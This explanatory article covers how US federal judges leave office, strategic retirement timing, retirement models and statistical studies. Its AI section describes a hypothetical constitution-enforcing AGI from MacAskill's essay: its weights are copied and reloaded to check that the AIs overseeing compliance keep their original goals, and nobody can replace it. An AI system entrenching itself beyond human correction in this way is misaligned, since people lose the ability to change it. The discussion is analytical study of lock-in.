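# Strategic retirement and death of judges, and AI guardians that neither age nor die

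## How judges leave office and what an AI guardian would be

Many countries give a court the last word on what their constitution means. In the United States that court is the Supreme Court, whose nine justices have life tenure, meaning they hold office until they die, resign, retire or are removed. An AI guardian would be an AI model with the same job. Nobody has built one, but some writers on the long-term future of AI take the idea seriously. One practical problem is that a judge's death eventually frees the seat if nothing else does, but an AI model has no natural lifespan, so its seat might never become vacant.

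### Life tenure and appointment

Article III of the US Constitution lets Supreme Court justices, court of appeals judges and district court judges serve "during good behavior", which in nearly every case means for life, according to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*. Congress cannot cut their salaries while they serve, and they have no mandatory retirement age. They can be removed only if the House of Representatives impeaches them and the Senate convicts them. The House has impeached only one Supreme Court justice, Samuel Chase in 1804, and the Senate acquitted him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Appointment Process* (2022).

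All this is meant to keep judges independent. Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 78, one of the essays urging ratification of the Constitution, that nothing could do more for the firmness of the courts than "permanency in office". A judge whom the President and Congress cannot dismiss has less reason to please them. But this protection also means that almost nobody except the judge can end a tenure that has gone on too long.

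To fill a vacancy, the President nominates a candidate, the Senate Judiciary Committee normally holds hearings, and the full Senate votes on whether to confirm. The courts have no role in this process, according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*, so a departing judge has no formal say over the choice. Presidents can also fill a seat temporarily while the Senate is in recess, though none has done so for the Supreme Court since 1958. Most Presidents look for nominees who share their political views, and a hostile Senate majority can block them. In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* reported that Democrats could choose to hold any Supreme Court vacancy open if they regained the Senate.

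### The pension and senior status

For the first eighty years of the federal courts, judges who stepped down lost all pay, so they tended to stay, sometimes long after they had become unable to do the work. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Evolution of Judicial Retirement* describes Justice Robert Grier, whose attendants carried him to the bench after strokes left him paralysed. In 1869 Congress passed the first judicial pension law, which gave full salary for life to judges who retired at seventy or older with at least ten years of service. Grier became its first beneficiary in January 1870, after his colleagues had pleaded with him to go, and died seven months later.

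The rule has been more flexible since 1984. A judge now qualifies once age and years of service add up to 80, with a minimum age of 65 and at least ten years on the bench. The table in govinfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the official text of the statute, runs from age 65 with 15 years of service to age 70 with 10. A judge who joins the bench at 50 qualifies at 65, one who joins at 58 qualifies at 69, and one who joins at 62 qualifies at 72.

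A judge who meets this "Rule of 80" can retire fully or take senior status. A judge who retires fully gives up the office and receives an annuity fixed at the final salary. A senior judge keeps the office but leaves regular active service, usually with a lighter caseload. Senior judges still receive pay rises if each year they do roughly as much work as an average active judge does in three months. Together they handle about a fifth of all district and appellate cases. Either choice opens a vacancy, even if a senior judge keeps a full caseload.

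On the Supreme Court the difference between the two matters less, because a justice in senior status can sit on lower courts but no longer on the Supreme Court. William O. Douglas, who retired in 1975 after more than 36 years of service, insisted that he could still take part in the Court's cases, and the other justices signed a memorandum telling him that he could not. Resignation in the strict sense, which means leaving before qualifying for the pension, is rare. Arthur Goldberg resigned in 1965 to become ambassador to the United Nations, and Abe Fortas resigned in 1969 amid criticism of his outside consulting.

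The pension affects when judges leave as well as whether they can afford to. Leaving before they qualify is expensive. Once they qualify, the annuity matches their salary, so they give up little or nothing by leaving, and other motives can have more influence on the timing. The political scientist Christine Nemacheck reports in Good Authority that several analyses of federal judges found that qualifying for benefits influences departures more than politics does, although the evidence for political timing is somewhat stronger on the Supreme Court.

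### Three questions about any departure

Accounts of judges' departures often fail to distinguish what triggers the departure, who could foresee or choose its date, and who names the successor.

The Congressional Research Service attributes 48 of the 113 Supreme Court vacancies between 1791 and 2020, or 42 per cent, to the death of a sitting justice. Deaths caused 30 of the 51 vacancies before 1900. After 1954, retirements caused 20 of 25 vacancies and deaths only three, most recently those of Antonin Scalia in 2016 and Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 2020. Pensions may well explain part of the change, but these counts alone cannot show it, since medicine and the age of appointees also changed over the same two centuries.

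A justice who retires can choose the day, how much warning to give and even the conditions. Sandra Day O'Connor announced on 1 July 2005 that she would leave once the Senate had confirmed her successor, which it did on 31 January 2006, so her seat was never empty. Stephen Breyer attached a similar condition to his announcement in January 2022, but Harold Burton gave only a week's notice in October 1958. A justice who dies in office cannot make these choices. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Vacancies During Midterm Election Years (1914-2022)* (2026) records that Robert Jackson died on 9 October 1954, 24 days before an election in which control of the Senate changed hands.

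Illness falls somewhere in between. Since 1939 a judge with a permanent disability has been able to retire without meeting the Rule of 80, on full salary after ten years of service and half salary before that. Illness may leave a judge little real choice, but the judge still has to certify the disability to the President in writing. Some judges hold out, as Justice Stephen Field did until he was 81, long after his faculties had declined.

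Congress tried to address such cases in 1919 with a law that let the President appoint an additional judge alongside one who was eligible to retire but too disabled to do the job. Earlier proposals would have gone further and relieved the older judge of most duties, which opponents said amounted to removal. Under the 1919 law, the disabled judge kept the office and its powers. Presidents used it only ten times in the following century.

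No one chooses the date on which a judge's fixed term ends. Judges of the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, serve 15 years, bankruptcy judges serve 14, and full-time magistrate judges serve eight. All three terms are renewable, so whoever appoints the judge can keep the incumbent when a term ends. The appointers are not always politicians, since sitting judges choose bankruptcy and magistrate judges.

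| Kind of departure | What triggers it | Who could foresee or choose the date | Who names the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in office | The judge's death | Nobody chooses it; age and illness give only a rough warning | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| Voluntary retirement | The judge's decision, usually after qualifying for the pension | The judge chooses the date and how much notice to give | The President, with the Senate's consent |
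| Retirement forced by illness | A permanent disability, which the judge certifies | Others may see it coming, but the judge decides when to certify | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| End of a fixed term | The calendar | Everyone knows the date from the day of appointment | The President and Senate for the Court of Federal Claims; other judges for bankruptcy and magistrate posts |

For judges with life tenure, the last column never changes. By law, the president and Senate in office when the seat becomes vacant choose the successor, so the date of departure largely determines who makes the choice. A judge has no vote on a successor but can still influence the result by choosing when to leave.

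Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, but Republicans kept control of it until January. Commentators speculated that Justice Samuel Alito, a conservative aged 76, would retire in time for President Trump and the Republican Senate to replace him. Republican leaders had no way to create the vacancy themselves. Reason's *Don't Expect a Lame-Duck Supreme Court Vacancy* (2026) relays press reports, based on unnamed people close to Alito, that he meant to stay. He had said publicly in September that he would finish the Court's term whatever the election result.

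### MacAskill's constitution-enforcing AI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes an AI in a comparable office in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A dominant power in this world wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely, and he sets out four steps for doing so.

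1. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright, or the military and police AIs might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI when its meaning is in dispute.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
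4. As the AIs that oversee compliance learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still hold to their first goals.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to a Supreme Court that could "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" and question them directly.

The weights in the third step are the stored numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Engineers can copy them exactly, which nobody can do with a judge's mind. A model version is one fixed set of weights together with the instructions and software that run with it, so changing the weights creates a new version. Model retirement means ending a version's service, after which its operator may keep or delete the weights. The word "retirement" can mislead because the operator decides to retire a model, whereas judges make that decision for themselves.

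An AI guardian is an AI model with authority to interpret a constitution and to block or correct acts that violate it. This is narrower than MacAskill's first option, in which the AGI governs, and close to his second, in which it settles disputes and other machines act on its decisions. MacAskill's AGI would also have more power than a court, because judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings, while the AGI has enforcers built to obey the constitution it interprets.

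The essay uses the scheme to illustrate a possibility, and the first step rests on a strong assumption that engineers can give a very capable system exactly the goal they intend and confirm that they have succeeded. MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen, only that they are likely enough to matter. He is concerned about lock-in, a sharp and very long-lasting fall in the range of ways some feature of society could still turn out. The argument does not require a single world power, since one country could build such a system for itself, or two countries could use one to enforce a treaty.

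### A hypothetical office

No AI system is known to hold binding authority over a constitution. The closest exception is Albania's Diella, an AI system that the government presented as a virtual minister in September 2025. Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the presidential decrees behind it. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges described Diella as a platform for processing public procurement data, with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. They added that no technological system can create, enlarge, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies, and that institutions must be able to suspend such a system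 if someone may have manipulated its data.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court found that it lacked jurisdiction over the request and did not confirm that the arrangement was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The majority did find, more narrowly, that Diella does not hold a constitutional office of its own.

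Courts use AI in a supporting role. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) mentions systems that summarise evidence, recommend sentences and draft judgments. Mondaq's *The Judiciary In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* describes a commercial court in Istanbul that acknowledged using AI to research and translate foreign law, but stressed that the judge alone weighed the evidence and decided the case. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to go further and produce and enforce law, and notes that they can already write constitutions and opinions resembling those of judges. The ability to write an opinion does not give an AI agent the power to bind a government with it.

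Suppose a country did install a guardian of the kind MacAskill describes. The versions at work would change as they learned, but the original, which sets the standard for every later version, would stay in place. It would not fall ill, and the scattered copies are meant to prevent accidental loss, the event most like a death. None of the four steps gives anyone the power to replace it.

An AI guardian would not fall ill or die, so its office would become vacant in other ways. Someone with authority over the guardian could decide to replace it, and would then have the control over timing that a retiring judge has now. A rule could fix the date in advance, as a term of office does. Or the guardian could fail unexpectedly, through a flaw or an attack.

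## Strategic retirement and when it pays a judge to leave

Strategic retirement is when judges who can choose when to retire leave or stay on to affect who names their successor.

### What counts as strategic

A departure is strategic only if the judge had a real choice of date and would have chosen a different one if the political outlook had been reversed. Many retirements that look political fail this test. Justice Tom Clark stepped down in 1967 under Lyndon Johnson, whose views were close to his own, but he did so to let his son Ramsey become Attorney General, according to Chabot (2019), in *Do Justices Time Their Retirements Politically?* His successor's politics seem to have had little to do with the decision.

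Pensions can make a retirement look strategic, since some judges happen to qualify under a friendly President. *The Law and Policy of Judicial Retirement*, a study of federal district judges, found that wealthier and more capable judges respond less to the pension incentive. Other judges leave because they are tired or want a different job. In *Strategic Retirement in Comparative Perspective*, Pérez-Liñán and Arana Araya (2017) studied supreme courts in six presidential systems and urged researchers to pay more attention to "sincere" motives for retiring, political ambition and pressure from politicians.

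Since nobody can observe a motive, researchers usually measure how well a departure fitted the politics of the day. Chabot uses scores that place justices, Presidents and senators on one scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The justices' scores come from their votes in cases that divided the Court. She calls a retirement politically timed if the distance between the justice and the President is below 0.396, the median for all the departures she studied. Clark's retirement was politically timed by that measure, even though he left because of his son's career.

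A strategic retirement can also fail. In June 1968 Chief Justice Earl Warren feared that his health would decline and that Richard Nixon would win the coming election and choose his successor. He told President Lyndon Johnson that he wished to retire and hoped for a like-minded successor. Senators filibustered Johnson's nominee, Abe Fortas, and Nixon won. Warren could have tried to withdraw his retirement letter but let it stand, reportedly because he did not want his departure to look purely partisan. He later said he regretted leaving.

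A judge can also stay on to stop a President they oppose from filling the seat. Justice William O. Douglas refused to resign "until we get a Democratic president", and stayed on after a severe stroke until his health forced him out under Gerald Ford, a Republican. A judge who would have stayed under any President, for example because they enjoy the work, is not staying strategically.

### What the judge has to weigh

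A judge considering retirement has to weigh more years in office against having a like-minded successor. The judge also has to guess whether a friendly President and Senate will be able to fill the seat again later, and whether death or illness will come first.

Most justices place a high value on more years in office. The job brings power and prestige, and recent justices have also had a lighter workload and many chances to travel and lecture. A justice who retires cannot change their mind later. The main financial incentive is to leave, since justices could earn far more in private practice. *Justices on Yachts* (2024) argues that rich patrons can cancel out this incentive by funding a luxurious life for a justice whose votes they favour, so that the justice stays on the Court longer. In its model, patrons spend most on justices who are old and ideologically far from their likely replacements.

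The value of a like-minded successor depends on how closely Presidents can match the departing judge. Chabot ranked the justices by their votes and counted the places between each departing justice and the successor. Justices who left under an ideologically close President averaged 1.58 places from their successors, compared with 3.09 for the rest. Good timing therefore brought the successor about a place and a half closer on a court of nine, but it did not guarantee a close match. Sandra Day O'Connor was the middle justice when she retired under a President of her own party, but her successor, Samuel Alito, voted two places to her right, and she later made her disappointment clear.

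In symbols, let *Y* be the number of further years the judge can expect to serve by staying. Let *S* be the number of years in office that the judge would give up to have a like-minded successor instead of an opposed one. Let *p* be the chance that leaving now produces a like-minded successor, and *q* the chance that waiting does. Leaving now pays if

*S* × (*p* − *q*) > *Y*

When a window is about to close, *q* is roughly the chance that the judge lasts until the next one could open, multiplied by the chance that it does open.

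A judge loses almost nothing by waiting to retire while a friendly President can choose the successor, because that President would fill the seat even if the judge died suddenly. William Rehnquist, for example, died in office in 2005 under George W. Bush, whose views were close to his. The pressure to leave is greatest just before this opportunity ends.

*A Theory of Justices' Retirement* (Bustos and Jacobi, 2015) formally models this choice. In the model, the justices, the President and the Senate are rational, and each wants to bring the Court's median as close as possible to their own views. The median is the fifth of the nine justices when they are ranked from most liberal to most conservative. In a case that splits the Court along ideological lines, the median justice's vote decides which side wins.

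In this model, a justice's reasons to leave depend on who else is on the Court. Suppose there are six conservatives and three liberals, and a liberal replaces the most conservative justice. The median moves only one place, from the second most moderate conservative to the most moderate, and conservatives can still win 5–4. If another liberal then replaces another conservative, the median justice is a liberal, so the second loss matters much more than the first. It also matters whether the departing justice is moderate or extreme. Replacing a very conservative justice with a slightly less conservative one leaves the median where it was, but almost any replacement for the median justice will move it.

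The chance of a forced exit also affects whether a judge leaves. Chabot quotes Bustos and Jacobi's result that justices who think this chance is practically zero will always stay. The only reason to leave early is the risk of having to leave at a worse time.

In *A Theory of Judicial Retirement*, an earlier version of their paper, Bustos and Jacobi (2014) complained that researchers had spent fifty years choosing variables based on unstated assumptions and getting conflicting results. Their own assumption is explicit but narrow, since a justice may care more about having someone carry on their views than about the median. Chabot bases her analysis on this broader aim.

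### An example with a life table

Suppose two male judges are 76 and 78, the ages of Alito and Clarence Thomas in November 2026, and their window is about to close. If they leave now, each has a 90 per cent chance of a like-minded successor. If they stay, there is an even chance of another window in six years. Suppose also that an opponent will replace either judge if he dies before then, and that each will leave after six years whether or not a window has opened. Six years is a realistic wait, since the conservative legal commentator Ed Whelan thought that Republicans might not regain the Senate until 2033, according to Kruzel, in *Conservative Supreme Court justices in spotlight after Democratic landslide*. The two political probabilities are invented for the example.

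The death rates below come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses US mortality in 2023. The last three rows follow from those rates and the assumptions above.

| | Judge aged 76 | Judge aged 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying within one year | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Chance of dying within two years | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Chance of dying within six years | 25.8% | 30.8% |
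| Expected years of service over the next six | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Chance that waiting produces a like-minded successor | 37% | 35% |
| Years in office a like-minded successor must be worth for leaving to pay | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Of every 100,000 men in the life table, 60,675 are alive at 76 and 44,998 at 82, so the younger judge has a 74 per cent chance of living another six years. Halving that gives a 37 per cent chance that waiting will work. Leaving now raises the chance of a like-minded successor by 53 percentage points but means giving up 5.3 expected years on the bench. Dividing 5.3 by 0.53 gives ten, so he should leave only if he would give up more than ten years in office to have a like-minded successor instead of an opposed one.

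For a judge two years older, this threshold is only slightly lower, at about nine years. The assumptions about politics matter far more. If the chance of another window in six years were 80 per cent instead of 50, the younger judge's threshold would rise to 17 years. If a judge who left at once had only an even chance of a like-minded successor, it would rise to about 41 years, so hardly any judge would leave.

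The life table describes average American men, and Supreme Court justices probably live longer because they are wealthier and get better medical care. But the table covers only death, not illness. Of the 25 departures that Chabot studied, from the mid-1950s to 2018, nine were retirements forced by illness and only two were deaths in office. A judge who looked only at death rates could badly underestimate the risk of having to leave at the wrong time.

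### Five hard cases

Poor health forced Thurgood Marshall to retire in 1991 under George H. W. Bush, whose ideology score was 1.182 away from his, the widest gap in Chabot's data. Marshall had little choice of date, so his departure was not strategic. He had turned down a much better opportunity in 1980, when he was 72, qualified for a pension and could have let Jimmy Carter replace him before Ronald Reagan took office. He told a reporter, "I was appointed for life, and I intend to serve out my term!" He may have stayed through the 1980s in the hope of another Democratic President, but that remark suggests he would have stayed anyway.

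David Souter, appointed by a Republican President, voted with the liberals and retired in 2009 under Barack Obama. His ideology score was only about 0.10 from Obama's, and his successor, Sonia Sotomayor, took up much the same position on the Court. A strategic judge would have been happy with that result, though a researcher who looked only at party would say that Souter retired at the wrong time. Souter did not say publicly that he had planned it this way, so calling his retirement strategic is an inference from the outcome.

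Anthony Kennedy retired in 2018, a few months before midterm elections, while Republicans held the White House and the Senate. A Republican had appointed him, but his votes put him in the centre of the Court, far from the leaders of both parties. In his last term he fully agreed with Neil Gorsuch, Donald Trump's first appointee, in only 52 per cent of divided cases. Chabot therefore counts him as having retired under an ideologically distant President. But a judge might want their old party to fill the seat even after drifting away from it. Byron White, appointed by a Democrat, passed up chances to retire under Reagan and the elder Bush, who were closer to his views, and waited for Bill Clinton. He reportedly said that leaving under a Democrat would be fitting. If Kennedy thought the same way, his retirement was strategic, even though he could not expect his successor to vote as he did. Chabot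 also notes that overtures from the White House may have influenced him.

Stephen Breyer passed up a chance to retire under Obama and left in 2022 under Joe Biden, when Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate and midterm elections were months away. This is when the model predicts a strategic judge would retire. He made his departure conditional on a successor being in place, which protected him against a failed nomination like the one that had thwarted Warren. A judge who only wanted to keep the Court at full strength might set the same condition, but that motive does not explain why Breyer chose that year.

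Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision to stay on the Supreme Court was at least partly strategic, because she was thinking about her successor, but she was not trying to keep the seat from an opponent. In 2014 she said that people were "misguided" if they thought Obama could appoint "someone like me". She preferred to go on casting her own votes because she thought even a friendly President would have to choose someone further from her views. She had some evidence for this. When John Paul Stevens retired in 2010, Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate, yet his successor, Elena Kagan, ranked three places closer to the conservatives by her votes.

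Ginsburg was also relying on a Democrat to win the 2016 election and on the Senate to cooperate. She was 81 at the time of the interview, and by Social Security Administration figures an average woman of that age has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching 83, before any allowance for Ginsburg's own health. When Trump won, she had to live another four years to outlast his term, and an average woman of 83 has about a 75 per cent chance of doing that. She died in September 2020, four months before his term ended, and he filled the seat. Many liberals now see her choice as a serious miscalculation.

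### Alito and Thomas in 2026

In 2026 the Court had a 6–3 conservative majority, and some Republicans hoped its two oldest members would leave while the party still controlled the Senate. That spring, The New Republic's *How an Alito Retirement Could Allow Trump to Reshape the Supreme Court* explained that replacing Alito would not change the balance of the Court, but a younger conservative could hold the seat for decades and a Democratic President would be less likely to fill it. Stanton's *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (2026) reported that neither justice left before the midterms, in which Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats.

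Alito told CBS News that at his age he had to ask himself every year whether to retire, and that he had stayed because he thought he could still make a valuable contribution. He told Bloomberg in September that the election would not change his plans and that he had decided "many months ago". If that is true, his decision was not strategic, because a different political outlook would not have changed it. Judges have reasons to say this even when it is untrue, but Alito's actions matched his words, since he gave up the best chance his party was likely to have for years to replace him.

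After the election, some activists urged both men to resign at once so that the outgoing Senate could confirm replacements. Whelan saw a "very high risk" that the Senate would fail to confirm anyone, because three departing Republican senators had fallen out with Trump and two others were unlikely to support his choice. In the worked example, this risk means a much lower *p*, and even a small fall in *p* greatly weakens the case for leaving.

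A rushed exit would also have looked bad. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, told Kruzel that justices often consider politics when they think about retiring but "do not like to broadcast that they do so". He thought neither justice would leave in the next few months without a health crisis, because doing so would be too "nakedly political". Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and a critic of the conservative majority, put the odds at "close to nil". He called such a move "institutionally catastrophic", because it would support the charge that the Court is just another arm of party politics and encourage Democrats to restructure it. That damage would fall partly on the conservative majority that the resignation was meant to protect.

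Thomas reportedly told a clerk in 1993 that he would serve until 2034 and make liberals' lives miserable for 43 years, because they had done the same to his. This motive is political, but it concerns his own time on the Court rather than his successor. If he stays until May 2028, he will become the longest-serving justice in history. Jonathan Adler, a law professor writing in Reason, predicted that neither Thomas nor Alito would retire during Trump's current term.

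No Supreme Court vacancy had opened by about the start of December. The Blaze's *Justice Alito offers dire outlook on the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Alito gave a speech in late November warning of a campaign to intimidate justices and change the Court's membership. He did not sound like someone about to leave. Meanwhile, the outgoing Senate was confirming lower-court judges. Common Dreams' *10 Senate Democrats Join Republicans in Confirming Trump Judge to Lifetime Seat* reports that it confirmed a district judge in Alaska, the 62nd life-tenured judge of Trump's second term.

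The life table gives a rough idea of what the two justices risk by staying. If their risks are independent and average for their ages, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will die within six years, but only an 8 per cent chance that both will. Conservatives would lose the median only if liberals filled both seats. By that standard, staying is less reckless than the justices' ages suggest, though serious illness could also force either of them out.

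### What is wrong with timing a retirement

The usual complaint about strategic retirement, made in Bruenig's *The SCOTUS Design Is Gamed By Strategic Retirements* (2021), is that it lets sitting judges in effect choose the political leanings of their successors "into perpetuity". Suppose a conservative joins the Court at 50, leaves under a Republican President at 75, and is followed by another 50-year-old who does the same. Democrats could win most of the elections in that half-century and never fill the seat. Bruenig does not object to justices being unelected, since elected politicians appoint them just as they appoint the Secretary of the Treasury.

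One reply is that judges may reasonably care whether their successors will continue their legal views. A judge who has spent thirty years defending a way of reading the constitution presumably believes that it is correct, and that people will lose rights or protections if the Court abandons it. Timing a retirement breaks no law, and the President and the Senate still make the appointment. Every possible date also favours somebody, and a judge who follows politics will know whom it helps.

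Bruenig's "perpetuity" is also an exaggeration. A seat stays with one side only if every holder stays healthy until that side can choose a successor, and every successor votes as expected. Twelve of the 25 departures in Chabot's data were involuntary, and justices such as Souter and White moved away from the party that appointed them.

Still, caring about the future of one's legal views does not justify every way of protecting them. Judges can legitimately influence later courts by writing opinions that bind lower courts and may persuade their successors. Timing a retirement for political reasons also gives them a say in who replaces them. The Constitution gives that choice to elected politicians, which lets the Court change gradually as voters change their minds. A judge's sincerity does not justify taking part in that choice, because judges on the other side are just as sincere. If they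 all time their exits, the Court's membership depends less on elections and more on whose health fails while the other side holds power.

The practice also makes it harder for the public to believe that judges decide cases impartially. Nominees routinely promise to put politics aside, and a judge who times retirement around an election seems not to have done so. Warren seems to have been concerned enough about this to let Nixon choose his successor.

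Staying on to block an opponent is harder to defend than leaving early to help a friend. When a healthy judge leaves early, the public usually gets a younger judge who can do the work, whereas a failing judge who stays may leave people with cases before the court depending on someone who can no longer follow the arguments. Douglas was open about his willingness to stay on in decline, saying, "Even if I'm only half alive, I can still cast a liberal vote".

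## Statistical evidence on how often judges time their departures

Douglas said openly that he was waiting for a Democratic President, but few judges are so frank, and a few famous cases cannot show how common such timing is. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many departures. If judges time their exits, they should leave more often when the President belongs to the same party as the President who appointed them, after allowing for age, health and pensions. Researchers call this the politicized departure hypothesis.

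### The yearly odds of retirement

Researchers usually test the hypothesis with an event-history model. The data contain one record for each year that each justice served, so a justice who retired in his twentieth year contributes 20 records, and only the last ends in a retirement. The researcher uses these records to estimate the hazard of retirement, which is the probability that a justice in office at the start of a year retires during that year. Justices who die in office drop out of the data at that point and are not counted as retirements.

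Stolzenberg and Lindgren (2010), in *Retirement and death in office of U.S. Supreme Court justices*, applied this method to every justice from 1789 to 2006. In simplified form, with *h* as the hazard, a model like theirs is

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × pension + *b*₃ × health + *b*₄ × tenure + *c* × politics

Here "politics" equals 1 when the President is in the first two years of a term and belongs to the same party as the President who appointed the justice. The number *c* measures how much meeting both conditions changes a justice's chance of retiring if age, pension, health and tenure stay the same.

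The fraction *h* / (1 − *h*) is the odds of retiring. A hazard of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Campbell, in *Mortality with Meep*, an actuary's blog, quotes the study's estimate of *c* as 0.985, which multiplies the odds of retirement by about 2.7. This figure compares the best political conditions with the worst, in which a President of the other party is in the third or fourth year of a term, so it combines the effects of the President's party and the stage of the term.

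Press reports usually round this figure to 2.6 and often misdescribe it. ABA Journal's *Speculation swirls over Supreme Court retirements* reported that a justice was "about 2.6 times more likely to retire" under these conditions, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The two ratios are nearly the same when retirement is rare. Justices retired in 2.8 per cent of all the years they served, and multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises a 2.8 per cent annual chance of retirement to about 7.2 per cent, roughly two and a half times as high. For an elderly justice with a 20 per cent annual chance, the same change in the odds only doubles it to 40 per cent.

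Either way, the effect is large. In the same study, each extra year of age raised the odds of retirement by about 6 per cent, so favourable politics raises the odds about as much as being 17 years older. Yet a justice with a hazard of 7.2 per cent has a 93 per cent chance of staying for the year. Politics can therefore strongly influence retirement even if most justices stay through most politically favourable years.

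Health is the hardest factor to hold constant. For justices who had since died, Stolzenberg and Lindgren estimated health from the number of years each had left to live, which is a better measure of a group's average health than of one person's. Other researchers used the number of opinions a justice wrote, which depends on much besides health. Judges probably also respond to how healthy they believe they are, which no dataset records.

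### The same judges before and after an election

*Judges as Party Animals* (Stolzenberg and Lindgren, 2021), a later study by the same two researchers, avoids the need to measure health. It relies on the fact that a judge's health, finances and family life usually change little over a year or so, while the President's party can change in a day. For each of the 11 elections between 1920 and 2016 in which the White House changed parties, the researchers counted all voluntary departures (retirements, resignations and moves to senior status) in the 270 days before the election and the 270 days after the inauguration. They covered all the federal courts with life tenure, whereas most earlier studies had left out district judges, who are the great majority of judges on those courts.

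Democrat Barack Obama's victory in the 2008 presidential election illustrates the comparison. The odds ratio for Republican appointees can be calculated from the study's counts.

| Party of appointing President | Judges in the data | Left in the 270 days before the election | Left in the 270 days after the inauguration | Odds of leaving, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 499 | 12 | 26 | 2.18 |
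| Republican | 755 | 13 | 15 | 1.15 |

Departures by Democratic appointees rose by a factor of 2.18 once Obama took office, while departures by Republican appointees barely changed, rising by a factor of 1.15. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.90 and removes the effect of anything that made judges of both parties more likely to leave in 2009, such as a general change in working conditions.

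In ten of the 11 elections, appointees of the winning party had higher odds of leaving after the inauguration than before the election. If politics made no difference, each election would be like a coin toss, and ten or more results in this direction would occur only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that some judges time their departures.

The evidence on how many judges time their departures is weaker. The average odds ratio was 3.23, but unusually high values for 1952 and 1960 pulled it up. The 1952 election ended twenty years of Democratic Presidents, so some Republican appointees may have been waiting a long time to leave under a Republican.

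The combined totals give a better idea of the typical effect. Across all 11 elections, 225 appointees of the winning party left during the two periods, about 81 of them before the election and 144 after the inauguration. If they would otherwise have split evenly, with 112 or 113 in each period, about 32 departures, or 14 per cent, moved from the earlier period to the later one. Appointees of the losing party left slightly more often before the election, and using their pattern as the benchmark raises the share to about 18 per cent. That figure is probably too high, since some of them may have hurried to leave while their own party still held the White House.

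These percentages apply only to the months around a change of party, when a judge can gain a friendly President by waiting less than two years. The average effect shrank as Stolzenberg and Lindgren lengthened each period from six months to two years. They infer that judges who want to leave will delay for political reasons, but not indefinitely.

The effect also seemed stronger among Republican appointees. The researchers warned that they had not predicted this difference, which makes it harder to tell from statistical noise, according to a press release on the published version (Newswise, 2022).

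Stolzenberg and Lindgren suggest that judges may time their exits out of reciprocity as well as ideology. A judge might feel obliged to return the seat to the party that provided it, even if the judge no longer shares that party's views. They cannot separate the two motives with their data, because they classify judges only by the appointing President's party.

### Retirements by month on the courts of appeals

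In *The Disavowal of Decisionism*, Chen and Reinhart (2024) studied only the courts of appeals, which rank between the district courts and the Supreme Court. They counted departures by month, starting in 1802. In their terms, a judge who takes senior status "retires" and one who stops hearing cases altogether "resigns".

Some researchers argue that many earlier studies missed political timing because they used yearly data. Suppose two judges would normally leave in September but wait for the result of the November election and leave in December. Monthly figures would show a dip in September and a rise in December, but the total for the year would be the same.

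Chen and Reinhart compared retirements in each quarter before a presidential election with those in the quarter just after the election, allowing for differences between years and seasons. The clearest result was for judges whose party did not hold the White House. In the nine months before an election, 0.07 to 0.10 fewer of them retired each month than just after it, which adds up to 0.8 fewer retirements in each four-year cycle. Since about 7.5 appeals judges retired in a typical cycle, Chen and Reinhart conclude that at least 11 per cent of retirements were politically motivated.

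The pattern comes entirely from the years after 1975, when 4.6 retirements were missing out of about 31 in each cycle, or nearly 15 per cent. Before then, retirements did not clearly dip before elections. The dip was also much larger at the end of a President's second term than at the end of a first, when it was too small to distinguish from chance. A judge has more reason to wait when the President is almost certain to leave office than when he or she may be re-elected.

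The New York Times' *A Judge Retires. Just How Political Is That Decision?*, an opinion article about this research, gives the recent figure for timed retirements as 14.7 per cent of 273 federal judicial retirements between 1976 and 2019, or 40 seats. The journal article covers only the courts of appeals, and its average of 0.65 retirements a month over 420 months comes to exactly 273, so the estimate does not apply to district judges or to the Supreme Court. A Northwestern University press release, *Study reveals ‘feedback loop’ of political polarization in the U.S. Supreme Court* (2022), nevertheless describes the study as covering all federal judges.

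The dates covered are also in doubt. The estimate for the period after 1975 uses only 420 months (35 years), but there are 528 months between the start of 1976 and the end of 2019. Almost all the months before 1976 are present, so the main calculation may leave out most of the last decade of that period.

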